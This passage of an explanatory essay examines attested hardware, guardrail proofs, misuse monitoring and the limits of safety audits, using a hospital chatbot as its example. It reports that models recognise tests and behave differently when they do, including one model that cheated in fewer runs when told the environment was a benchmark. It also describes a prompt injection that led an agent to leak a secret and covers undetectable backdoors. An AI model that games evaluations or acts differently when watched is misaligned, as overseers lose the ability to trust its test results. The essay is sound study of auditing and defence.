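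The trial didn't fully achieve this. Gemini depends on proprietary functions that the team couldn't replace in time, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, a limitation it accepted. Outsiders also can't rebuild the operating system and get the same hash. Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

These gaps weaken the evidence more than they would in most settings, because Google both ran the cloud and owned the model. Trask and colleagues say that a TEE protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. Here the evaluators were relying on Google's services to show that Google couldn't read their questions. A third-party cloud, with an attestation service that the evaluator controls, would give stronger evidence.

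For the hospital, the more important limitation is that the trial only protected the secrecy of a test. The evaluators received the results, and the operators shut the TEE down. Trask and colleagues describe no step that would let a Gemini customer compare the tested weights with the weights now being served. The third stage of *Attestable Audits* provides that comparison. Trask and colleagues report how the trial worked but not how the model scored.

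They speculate that the same method could help test models with advanced hacking skills, because if a model altered its own weights or test environment, the TEE's hash would change and the machine would halt. This would require measurements that continue while the model runs, which ordinary attestation doesn't provide.

More trials are likely. NIST is collaborating with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers' and data owners' secrets. The hospital could even become the evaluator. According to IT Brief New Zealand, MLCommons and Google Cloud have launched a service that tests medical AI models on patient data inside TEEs without exposing the data or the model's code. The hospital's doctors would probably learn more from a score on the hospital's own cases than from one on a general benchmark.

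### What the hospital may conclude

If the provider used the full three-stage procedure and served the version that took the test, the hospital could conclude that a model with specific weights got the reported score on a specific test, and that the same weights produced the reply on the doctor's screen. This conclusion assumes that nobody has extracted the chip's keys and that the measured software works correctly. The procedure can't establish whether the test was a good measure of safety.

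The score also depends on the settings used in the test. Schnabl and colleagues ran the toxicity test at a temperature of 0.3. A provider could serve the same weights at a temperature of 1 or with a different system prompt, and the hash of the weights would stay the same. The auditor should list the temperature and system prompt with the result, and the serving TEE should measure them too.

A single score also depends partly on chance. In the prototype, the same quantised model scored 48.6, 51.4 and 52.6 per cent on MMLU questions on three CPU set-ups. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the smaller differences between these set-ups to randomness in text generation. A provider that needed 52 per cent to pass would therefore have an incentive to rerun a failed test.

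The provider might also try several models. Trask and colleagues cite a leading developer that tested 27 private versions on a public leaderboard and published the best result. Each of those scores could have had a valid attestation. A secret test makes this harder, because the auditor has to upload the questions for each run and can count the attempts. With a public test, the provider can repeat the run without the auditor and publish only the score it likes, so the hospital should ask for a record of every attempt.

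Chantasantitam and colleagues raise the same concern about individual replies, since a provider could generate several and attest only the most favourable one. They suggest that verifiers issue random challenges that expire, or accept only reports on whole sessions.

The signed record is useful even when the model fails. If the model recommends a dangerous dose despite its 98 per cent score, the hospital can give the regulator the question, the reply and proof that the reply came from the audited weights. The provider could not blame a different model, and the auditor could add the question to the next test.

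## Proving that safety filters and monitoring were running

A model that answered 490 of the auditor's 500 dosing questions safely still gave ten dangerous answers. Providers try to stop such answers with guardrails, but the hospital can't tell from the test score whether the guardrails are on. A provider could leave them off to save money, and most replies would look the same.

### From a filter to a signed reply

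To prove that a filter screened a reply, the provider puts the filter in the code that the hardware measures, so nobody can weaken it without changing the attestation report. The provider also closes every other route to the model. The hardware then signs each reply together with the filter's measurement, so the hospital can tell a filtered reply from one produced elsewhere.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for AI agents in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. Agents are programs that use a model to plan a task and carry it out with tools such as web search. The paper considers a developer who advertises a guardrail but skips it or runs an altered version. The guardrail is open source, but the developer keeps the agent secret because its instructions are commercially valuable.

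A public wrapper program containing the guardrail starts first, and the TEE measures it. The wrapper then loads the private agent, which the TEE does not measure. The agent can reach a model only through a relay inside the TEE, and the relay applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. When a reply is ready, the wrapper computes

d = H(question, reply)

and the TEE signs d together with the wrapper's measurement. The user checks the measurement as for any attestation report, and also compares d with a hash of the question and reply.

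Leaving the agent unmeasured lets the developer improve it without publishing a new reference value or repeating an audit. But if the agent could run commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the guardrail while the measurement stayed valid. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only written instructions from the developer, not programs.

### What the prototype cost and missed

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's TEEs. They simulated cheating 210 times by altering the guardrail's code, the attestation or the reply, and verification detected every attempt.

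| Step | Ordinary machine | Inside the TEE | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content check (Llama Guard 3) | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 30% |
| Reply in the same test | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 38% |
| Fact check (Loki) | 16.0 seconds | 20.4 seconds | 28% |
| Reply in the same test | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds | 25% |

Generating the attestation took another tenth of a second, and the user could check it in 5 milliseconds. A reply with a content check therefore took about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5, which is tolerable in a chat. Renting the machine cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, or 18.5 times as much, because the whole guardrail system had to fit in the TEE's memory. The ratio would be smaller for a provider that already rents large servers.

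The prototype proves less than a hospital would need. Both the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard ran on outside services that the wrapper called over the internet. The report can prove that the wrapper called those services, but not which models they ran. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust the services. In their demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the signature covered only the reply, not the question, so someone could attach a signed "yes, that dose is safe" to a question about a different drug.

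Filters make mistakes even when we can prove they ran. In these tests, Llama Guard caught 54 per cent of unsafe messages and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of safe ones. Suppose the hospital's filter had the same error rates, and 20 of 10,000 requests a day led to dangerous replies. The filter would stop about 11 of those replies, let nine through and flag about 1,100 harmless ones, all with valid signatures.

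Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the method as "proof-of-safety". They are more concerned that a dishonest developer could use it to deceive people. Because the guardrail is public, the developer could find ways past it and still present a genuine proof, for example beside misleading financial advice, which a user might trust more because of the signature. They recommend that verifiers accept only guardrails that researchers have tested widely, since most users can't judge a filter from its code.

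### Private conversations and the search for misuse

The hospital wants a filter that protects its patients from the model. Providers also look for users who might harm others, such as someone planning a cyberattack. Confidential computing makes these users harder to find because it hides conversations from the provider. *FuseFSS* (2026), a paper on cryptography for private inference, acknowledges that such privacy may complicate abuse prevention.

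A filter running inside the TEE can still block individual requests. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, "not even Meta" can read conversations in Incognito Chat, which launched in May 2026. But the service can decline or redirect certain requests, as Quartz (2026) reported.

Investigating a pattern of requests is harder. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example of several questions that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attack. A filter that checks each request separately and then discards it would miss the pattern. Anthropic gave this reason for keeping conversations with its Fable 5 model for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that the rule overrode earlier agreements under which Anthropic had kept nothing.

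Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed systems that automatically examine stored conversations while the customer controls the storage or the encryption keys. In late November, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also begun testing inference inside attested hardware with a few business customers.

Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can use attestation to confirm that it does not log or export customers' data, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). An auditor could use the same method to confirm that another provider's software does keep a log.

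### Putting the rules inside the protected machine

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues that privacy and misuse prevention are compatible if auditors check how the software handles data rather than the data itself. Gloria Z wrote the post during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It appeared on the institute's governance blog but does not necessarily represent the institute's view.

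Under the proposal, every request inside the TEE passes through safety classifiers and scanners that look for patterns of misuse. If they flag something, the data goes to a second private system that decides what to do. Users could also satisfy access rules without giving their name, for example by using a zero-knowledge proof from an identity checker to show that they are over 18. The software also records metadata and computing use for each run, and regularly adds a summary to a transparency log.

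The hospital has good reason to reject an unfiltered machine, but a user planning an attack would prefer one, so an auditor has to check every machine that serves the model. Gloria Z points out that the operator could start a second virtual machine without monitoring, and the first machine's report would not show it. The model's owner could make this harder by releasing the key to the encrypted weights only to machines with the approved filter. That would restrain a company hosting someone else's model, but not an owner who already has the unencrypted weights.

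Attestation also can't settle who should write the rules. If the provider writes them alone, the hospital gets proof that the provider follows its own standard, however low. If a government writes them, it could use the same scanners to search for political opinions. Gloria Z counts surveillance in the name of AI governance among the worst possible failures. Publishing the rules would show users what the scanners look for, but would also help people evade them. An auditor could instead vouch for secret rules, as one could for secret code, but users would have to trust the auditor.

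When a scanner flags a conversation, it has to alert someone, or the misuse will continue. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert. If there were 16 categories and four severity levels, each alert would give OpenAI six bits of information, far too few to reveal a patient's notes. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes sending alerts directly to the customer, without requiring Anthropic's staff to review them.

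Either arrangement would suit a hospital that needs to know when a thief is using a doctor's login. Sending alerts to the customer works badly if the customer is misusing the model. OpenAI could still act on its limited signal, but without the conversation its staff would struggle to tell an attack from a false alarm. The one exception to the secrecy is that OpenAI keeps flagged images for human review, because it says the law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

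Filters need frequent updates, and each update changes the measurement. In *confidential processing*, a small provider describes building the accepted measurements into each open-source release of its journal app, so it can't change them without visibly shipping a new release (jer and extro, 2026). That makes secret changes difficult, but it would also delay an urgent fix to a filter.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) offers a more flexible basis for updates. Its system, Omega, measures the stable parts of the platform once and adds hashes of the parts that change, including the policy, to later reports. The hospital could keep its reference value for the platform and accept any new policy that a regulator had signed and logged. It would also have to reject old versions. Otherwise, the provider could return to a filter with a known flaw and still produce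 a valid report.

The report must cover settings as well as code. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security company Trail of Bits, which emphasised incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. If a setting turns off the filter and the measurement omits that setting, the provider can run the model unfiltered and still produce a report that shows nothing wrong.

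Finally, the hospital needs a plan for false alarms. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations as it works. With false flags limited to 5 per cent of harmless sessions, it detected 93.1 per cent of harmful excerpts, compared with 72.7 per cent for a language model reading the text. It reduced output by only 0.6 per cent but needed an extra GPU, which would also have to be inside the protected system. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, 2,000 harmless sessions a day would produce 100 false alarms. If the alerts go to the customer, the hospital has to employ people to review them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes.

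A safety filter might refuse to answer a doctor who asks about lethal doses while treating an overdose. Sending the question to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with some questions for Fable 5, would usually do less harm than refusing. The signed record should then identify the model that replied. OpenAI lets customers appeal by choosing to share the relevant content. Gloria Z's proposal would need a similar appeal process, because the second system could make the same mistake as the first.

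### When the model uses tools on other machines

A chatbot that looks up patient records or searches the web depends on machines outside the TEE. A single Omega report can cover the platform, GPU, agent code, model, adapters, policy, user input and result. Omega also checks each message to a tool or another agent against the policy before sending it. This check matters because, as *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out, an attested agent can still acquire new tools without anyone noticing. Omega's trusted components do not include the outside services themselves.

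An agent may also reach its model through a router, which forwards requests to several providers and can read or change them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the part of a router that handles messages inside a TEE, adding about 6 milliseconds per request. The user can then verify that the router passes messages on unchanged. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider and model are honest, so the proof covers only the router.

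Once data leaves the TEE, encryption on the original machine no longer protects it. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) require the system to log the exact contents, recipient and reason before it sends anything derived from a user's data. In their demonstration, a user asked about a café's opening hours, and a malicious instruction on a web page led the agent to send the user's secret elsewhere. The agent's answer gave only the opening hours, but the log showed that the secret had been sent.

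The log did not prevent the leak, and the design does not cover what recipients do with the data. The design does stop the provider from showing users a false log, because the attested agent reports the public key of the log it writes to and users check that their records carry that log's signature. Logging added 0.44 per cent to the time agents took on a benchmark with many calls to outside services.

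Evidence that spans several companies is less developed. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes checking an agent's model, tools and system prompt before it handles a request from another organisation. But its tests were simulations that did not measure the program files or the host machine.

### One request from question to answer

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's chatbot for a morphine dose for a patient with failing kidneys. The chatbot's provider combines an attested agent, a measured filter and a log of everything that leaves the TEE.

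| Step | What the evidence covers | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's app encrypts the question | Only the attested machine can read it | Whether the person using the login is the doctor |
| The filter checks the question | The approved filter ran with the approved settings | Whether it judged correctly |
| The agent requests the patient's kidney results | The exact request, its recipient and the policy that allowed it | Whether the hospital's record is correct |
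| The agent queries an outside drug database | The exact query and the recipient | What software the database runs and what its owner does with the query |
| The model writes a reply | The weights, adapters and system prompt | Whether the dose is right |
| The filter checks the reply and the TEE signs it | The question, the reply and the filter's measurement | Whether the filter missed a dangerous dose |
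| The doctor reads the reply | The app can verify the signature | What the doctor does next |

If a misplaced decimal point in the database makes the dose ten times too high, the model may copy it and the filter may miss it. If the agent also logs what it receives, investigators can trace the error to the database's reply. The database's owner may deny sending that reply, so both companies need matching records of the exchange. *AI Identity* (2026) recommends such records when one company's agent delegates work to another's. Attesting the database's software would show which program returned the dose, but someone would still have to check the dose against a medical reference.

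## Why a verified machine is not yet a safe model

In the morphine example, every signature can be valid while the dose is ten times too high. Stronger hardware wouldn't prevent this. Infrastructure can record which bits a machine loaded, how many operations it performed, how much power it drew and what data crossed its boundary. These measurements can't show whether a dose is dangerous, because that depends on the patient.

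### From machine facts to behaviour

Suppose someone copies the audited weights and fine-tunes the copy until it recommends ten times the correct dose of one rarely used drug. The copy takes up as much disk space as the original, needs as many operations per token and draws practically the same power. Its hash is different, but a hospital that knew only the two hashes couldn't tell which model was dangerous.

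One objection is that the weights, code, settings and input together determine the reply, so a full record of the machine already settles how the model behaves. In principle it does. But a hash only identifies the weights, and even a verifier who has the weights still has to find out what they do. That knowledge has to come from tests, from interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) or from mathematical proof. The case for the hospital's chatbot therefore has two premises:

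1. The machine served weights 5e2b with the listed software and settings.
2. Weights 5e2b, served that way, give safe advice in the conditions in which the hospital will use them.

The conclusion needs a premise about the machine and a premise about the weights, and infrastructure supports only the first. If a verifier is 99.9 per cent sure of that premise and 80 per cent sure that the weights give safe advice, it can be at most 80 per cent sure that both hold. Perfect hardware would not raise that limit, but a better test of the weights that made the verifier 90 per cent sure of the second premise would raise it to 90 per cent.

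A few conclusions about safety follow from the machine alone. A model on a server with no outside connection can't send patient notes to a stranger, whatever its weights contain. But it could still recommend a dangerous dose, because the doctors need to receive its replies. Even a cap on training compute shows that a model is safe only with a further premise about how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

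### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers argue that nobody can establish the premise about behaviour, often starting from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what programs do, not how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever recommend a dangerous dose. Suppose one could. For any harmless program P, we could write a new program that runs P and, if P finishes, recommends a dangerous dose. The new program is dangerous exactly when P finishes, so the checker would also tell us whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

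*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to any AI system that can carry out arbitrary computations. The paper also notes that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as its number of states. Attestation checks this kind of property. A machine can easily check whether a file's hash is 5e2b because the answer depends on the file's contents, not on what the model does.

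The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the hospital's model, though. It rules out a method that works for all programs, but it may still be possible to settle the question for a particular one. A network with fixed weights and limits on the length of its input and reply always finishes and has a finite number of possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all, with every random seed. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) therefore propose building AI systems that are guaranteed to halt, instead of checking arbitrary ones afterwards.

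Trying every input is still out of reach. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible 16-token prompts is

128,000^16 ≈ 5 × 10^81

which is more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A machine that had checked a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have finished the five-token prompts and about a ten-thousandth of the six-token ones. A patient's notes can run to thousands of tokens.

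Better methods reason about whole regions of inputs, but they can also become impossibly slow. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which pass data through their layers in one direction. This means no known method can complete the check for every such network without its running time growing impractically fast as the networks get larger. The result concerns the worst case, and the paper accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

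An agent that can write and run its own programs without limit is closer to the systems Rice's theorem covers. The infrastructure could make the number of possible runs finite again by imposing a time limit, but an agent can do a lot of harm in a short time.

### What a clean test leaves possible

In practice, the evidence about behaviour comes mostly from tests, and a test is only a sample. Suppose a later version of the model answers all 500 of the auditor's dosing questions safely. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is

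(1 − p)^500

which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.006. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a perfect score therefore still allows a failure rate of about 0.6 per cent. In a million requests, that would be 6,000 dangerous answers.

| Questions answered without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
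| 50,000 | 0.006% | 60 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The rule of thumb is three divided by the number of questions. Generating three million answers is affordable, but someone has to judge whether each one is safe. If an automatic marker wrongly passed one dangerous answer in ten, the real failure rate could be slightly above the figure in the table. If it wrongly failed one safe answer in 10,000, it would produce about 300 false alarms for people to review.

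The calculation also assumes that the questions are a random sample of what doctors will ask. An auditor who writes questions to provoke dangerous answers will probably find a higher failure rate than doctors would in ordinary use. But doctors could see a higher rate than the auditor did if they ask about situations the auditor didn't think of. The average rate is also a poor measure of the risk from deliberate misuse, because someone trying to misuse the model can keep looking for a prompt that works.

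OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tries to make tests more representative by simulating how a new model would respond to real conversations with identifying details removed. Outside auditors generally can't do the same because, as OpenAI acknowledges in a related post, developers usually can't share private conversations. Confidential computing makes this harder, since it can hide the conversations from the provider too. A provider could run the simulation inside a TEE and release only the failure rate, but users would have to agree to that use of their data.

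### Models that recognise tests

A test score is also misleading if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. Needham and colleagues (2025) had earlier found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

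*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often models think about being tested unprompted, or whether it changes what they do. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. When Anthropic suppressed one of a model's internal signals that it was being tested, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, according to the system card (the safety report published with a model) quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. The model had apparently been behaving somewhat better because it recognised the tests.

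A small experiment on a newer model found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that had exploitable flaws, so its low rate of cheating elsewhere may partly reflect an ability to spot traps.

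Anthropic's own measurements support this point. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that the system card gives almost no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

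Models can behave better or worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Merely telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its performance, and giving it a false purpose substantially worsened it. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

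An auditor therefore can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from the score. In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment for the same reason. If that evaluator had run its tests inside a TEE, the scores would have been authentic, but the evaluator still wouldn't have known how to interpret them.

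### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

A model may also contain a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key control its output. Testers can find crude backdoors, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test.

They considered classifiers, models that sort inputs into two groups. A scan might be urgent or not urgent, for example. An honest trainer produces a classifier h. A dishonest one produces a classifier h′ together with a key. For any input x, the holder of the key can compute a slightly altered input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

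h′(x′) = −h′(x)

The theorem has two versions, depending on what the tester can see:

- If the tester can only send inputs and read answers, a dishonest trainer can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient algorithm finds even one input on which it differs from the original. This assumes that digital signatures are secure.
- If the tester can also see the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honest one. This assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for particular kinds of simple network.

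"Efficient" means that the algorithm's running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The assumptions are standard in cryptography, so it would be unwise to rely on their being false. The restriction to simple networks matters more. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof for visible weights covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A trained language model has many layers, and nobody can write down the distribution of its weights, so there is no exact standard for what an honestly trained model looks like. Later researchers extended the result to language models, but their method depends on a cryptographic tool that is far too slow to use.

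In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The key holder can then make large changes to an input that hardly affect the output. Leaving out slower-growing factors, the backdoored and honest models differ statistically by about

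√(m/n)

With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100, that is 0.1, so even a tester with unlimited computing power who was shown one of the two at random could identify it correctly only about 55 per cent of the time. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn also told Bogdanov and colleagues about a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, where someone without the key can find stronger attacks than the key provides.

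None of these proofs covers the network behind a typical chatbot. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor in modern image classifiers that survived the defences it was tested against, but does not fully prove that the backdoor is undetectable. For chatbots, the results show that failing to find a backdoor doesn't prove there is none, but not that backdoors are common or easy to plant.

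The danger of a backdoor also depends on who could have planted it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. If a model can learn the rule for a secret trigger from those labels, so can a defender who has full access to the model and as many labelled examples of triggers as the attacker used. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory. Obtaining those examples may be difficult, and the result does not cover an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. The hospital therefore has more reason to worry about a dishonest developer than about a stranger who slipped bad examples into the training data.

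Here infrastructure could directly support the premise about behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the trainer prove that it ran an agreed procedure, with random numbers supplied by the verifier or generated jointly. Proving this cryptographically would take much more computation than the training itself. Attested hardware might require far less, as the attested fine-tuning described earlier took only 1.4 per cent longer than usual. But the verifier has to understand and trust the agreed procedure. If the hospital is paying the developer for its expertise in designing the training, the developer could hide a problem in the design.

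### After the test

Even an accurate finding can go out of date. Suppose the auditor tested the chatbot with doctors in mind, and the hospital later opens it to patients. Patients describe symptoms in different words and are less likely to notice an absurd dose. The hospital might also connect the chatbot to a new drug database, or a new drug might come onto the market. In every case, the weights still have the hash 5e2b. An attestation report that covers the system prompt and tools would reveal some of these changes, but it wouldn't show that patients were now asking the questions.

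New evidence can also weaken a finding without any change to the model or its users. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. A certificate that relied on the earlier assessment would have lost some of its support, even though every hash it listed still matched.

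### Running only models that carry proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) makes a more ambitious proposal, in which the hardware would also check the evidence about behaviour. It builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys a stated rule. Finding such a proof can be extremely hard, but a small program can check one mechanically. In their scheme, the developer writes a specification and attaches a proof that the model satisfies it. The chip checks the proof and runs the model only if the proof is valid.

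If this worked, an attestation report would provide evidence about the model's behaviour. The hospital could rely on the model meeting the specification without trusting the developer or whoever wrote the proof. It would also solve the sampling problem, since a proof covers every input the specification covers.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues developed a broader version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification. The guarantee depends on the model of the world being accurate. A proof that the chatbot never recommends an overdose for a patient's recorded weight would not protect a patient whose weight the clinic recorded incorrectly.

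Proofs about whole networks have so far covered much less than this. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 neurons for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One was that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. By 2022, an annual competition for verification tools included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. For some images, the tools could prove that small changes to selected pixels would not alter the label. Such a proof is useful, but it covers only slight variations of one image. Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 60 times as many parameters as that classifier, and the hospital would want a guarantee about every conversation.

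Tegmark and Omohundro respond that nobody needs to prove much about the network itself. AI tools could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. It would be simpler to leave the network as it is and put a small program between it and the doctor. This program would check every recommended dose against an approved table and block any that exceeded the limit. It is realistic to prove that a few hundred lines of code always do this.

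Until AI could do the work, writing proofs was a serious obstacle even for ordinary code. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, took around 20 person-years in the 2000s. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means they wrote it out so that a computer can check every step. Nobody has to trust the AI to accept the result, because a separate program checks the proof and rejects any invalid step.

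Proofs may benefit the infrastructure first. An attestation report can't show that an approved loader has a bug that lets it load unchecked weights, but a proof could rule that bug out. The same is true of bugs in filters' wrapper code and in the software that releases decryption keys. AI can now write such proofs at a cost that operators might accept.

Large networks remain harder to verify than Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved. A claim that a particular network never recommends a dangerous dose may be false, in which case no proof exists. Even if the claim is true, there may be no simpler reason for it than the combined effect of billions of weights, and the shortest proof could be too long to find or check. More capable AI might find structure that people have missed, so such proofs may still be possible.

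### Choosing what to prove

Critics reply that safety is harder to specify than to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem fits in one line and mathematicians agree on what it means, but "gives safe medical advice" has no comparable definition. The program that compares doses with a table would pass a model that recommends too little morphine for a patient in severe pain, recommends a permitted dose of the wrong drug, or answers every question with "ask a pharmacist".

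The hospital could add rules against each of these, but it would need a mathematical description of pain to rule out undertreatment and one of diagnosis to rule out the wrong drug. Each added rule also makes the specification longer and harder to check for mistakes. A proof would then show only that the model meets the specification, which may itself be wrong.

Regulators face the same difficulty with simpler rules, because better verification makes compliance more certain without improving the rule. Baker and colleagues warn that a limit on operations or on a risk score may fail to achieve its purpose even when everyone verifiably obeys it.

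This objection is weaker against claims about narrow hazards than against claims that a model is safe in general. The rule "No dose above the limit in this table" is incomplete, but doctors can read it, argue about it and correct it, which they can't do with billions of weights. A proof that the model follows the rule would remove one serious kind of error, and testers could then concentrate on the rest. The proposal therefore looks more promising for enforcing a few well-understood limits than for replacing judgments about how a model behaves.

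### When the machine undoes the finding

A safety finding also depends on verifying the machine. Suppose the auditor had an excellent test, or even a proof, and was 99 per cent sure that weights 5e2b give safe advice. If the hospital were only 60 per cent sure that its provider served those weights with the approved software, it could be at most 60 per cent sure that both claims were true. A provider with a stolen attestation key could present any model as the one the auditor assessed.

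A model with the right weights can also behave wrongly. The bug at Anthropic kept the most likely tokens from being chosen even though nobody had altered the model. An intruder could cause the same fault on purpose by changing the serving software. A proof can also fail without interference, because many proofs about networks treat their numbers as exact, while GPUs round them. If a proof shows that a safe answer outscores a dangerous one by less than the rounding error, the machine may still output the dangerous one.

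Compromised infrastructure can also corrupt a model before the audit. An attacker who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor without changing the training code or data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors can be undetectable in simple networks, even with the weights visible. An attestation report that covered the code and data but not the source of the random numbers would match its reference values even if the model contained the backdoor.

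## What an audit or certificate would require

The hospital needs the provider to serve weights 5e2b with the approved software, and it needs those weights to give safe advice. Either condition can suddenly stop being true. A useful certificate would combine the evidence for both and alert the hospital when some of that evidence is no longer valid.

### From a promise to a checkable claim

An audit or certificate needs a claim in which hardware can measure every item, such as "signed replies come from weights 5e2b at temperature 0.3, behind version 12 of the filter". An assessor can't check the claim "the chatbot is safe". The certificate also needs to state which servers, users and dates it covers and list what it excludes, because readers tend to assume that it covers whatever it doesn't mention.

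Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about the part it examined but misleading about the whole company. An auditor may test the safest product while the company also runs a riskier one. Settings may change after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent with tools. A company may protect its public service well but store the weights carelessly, so that a thief can run them without any filter. Listing the settings in the hospital's certificate would guard against the error caused by changed settings. To avoid misleading readers about the provider's other products, the certificate should explicitly exclude them.

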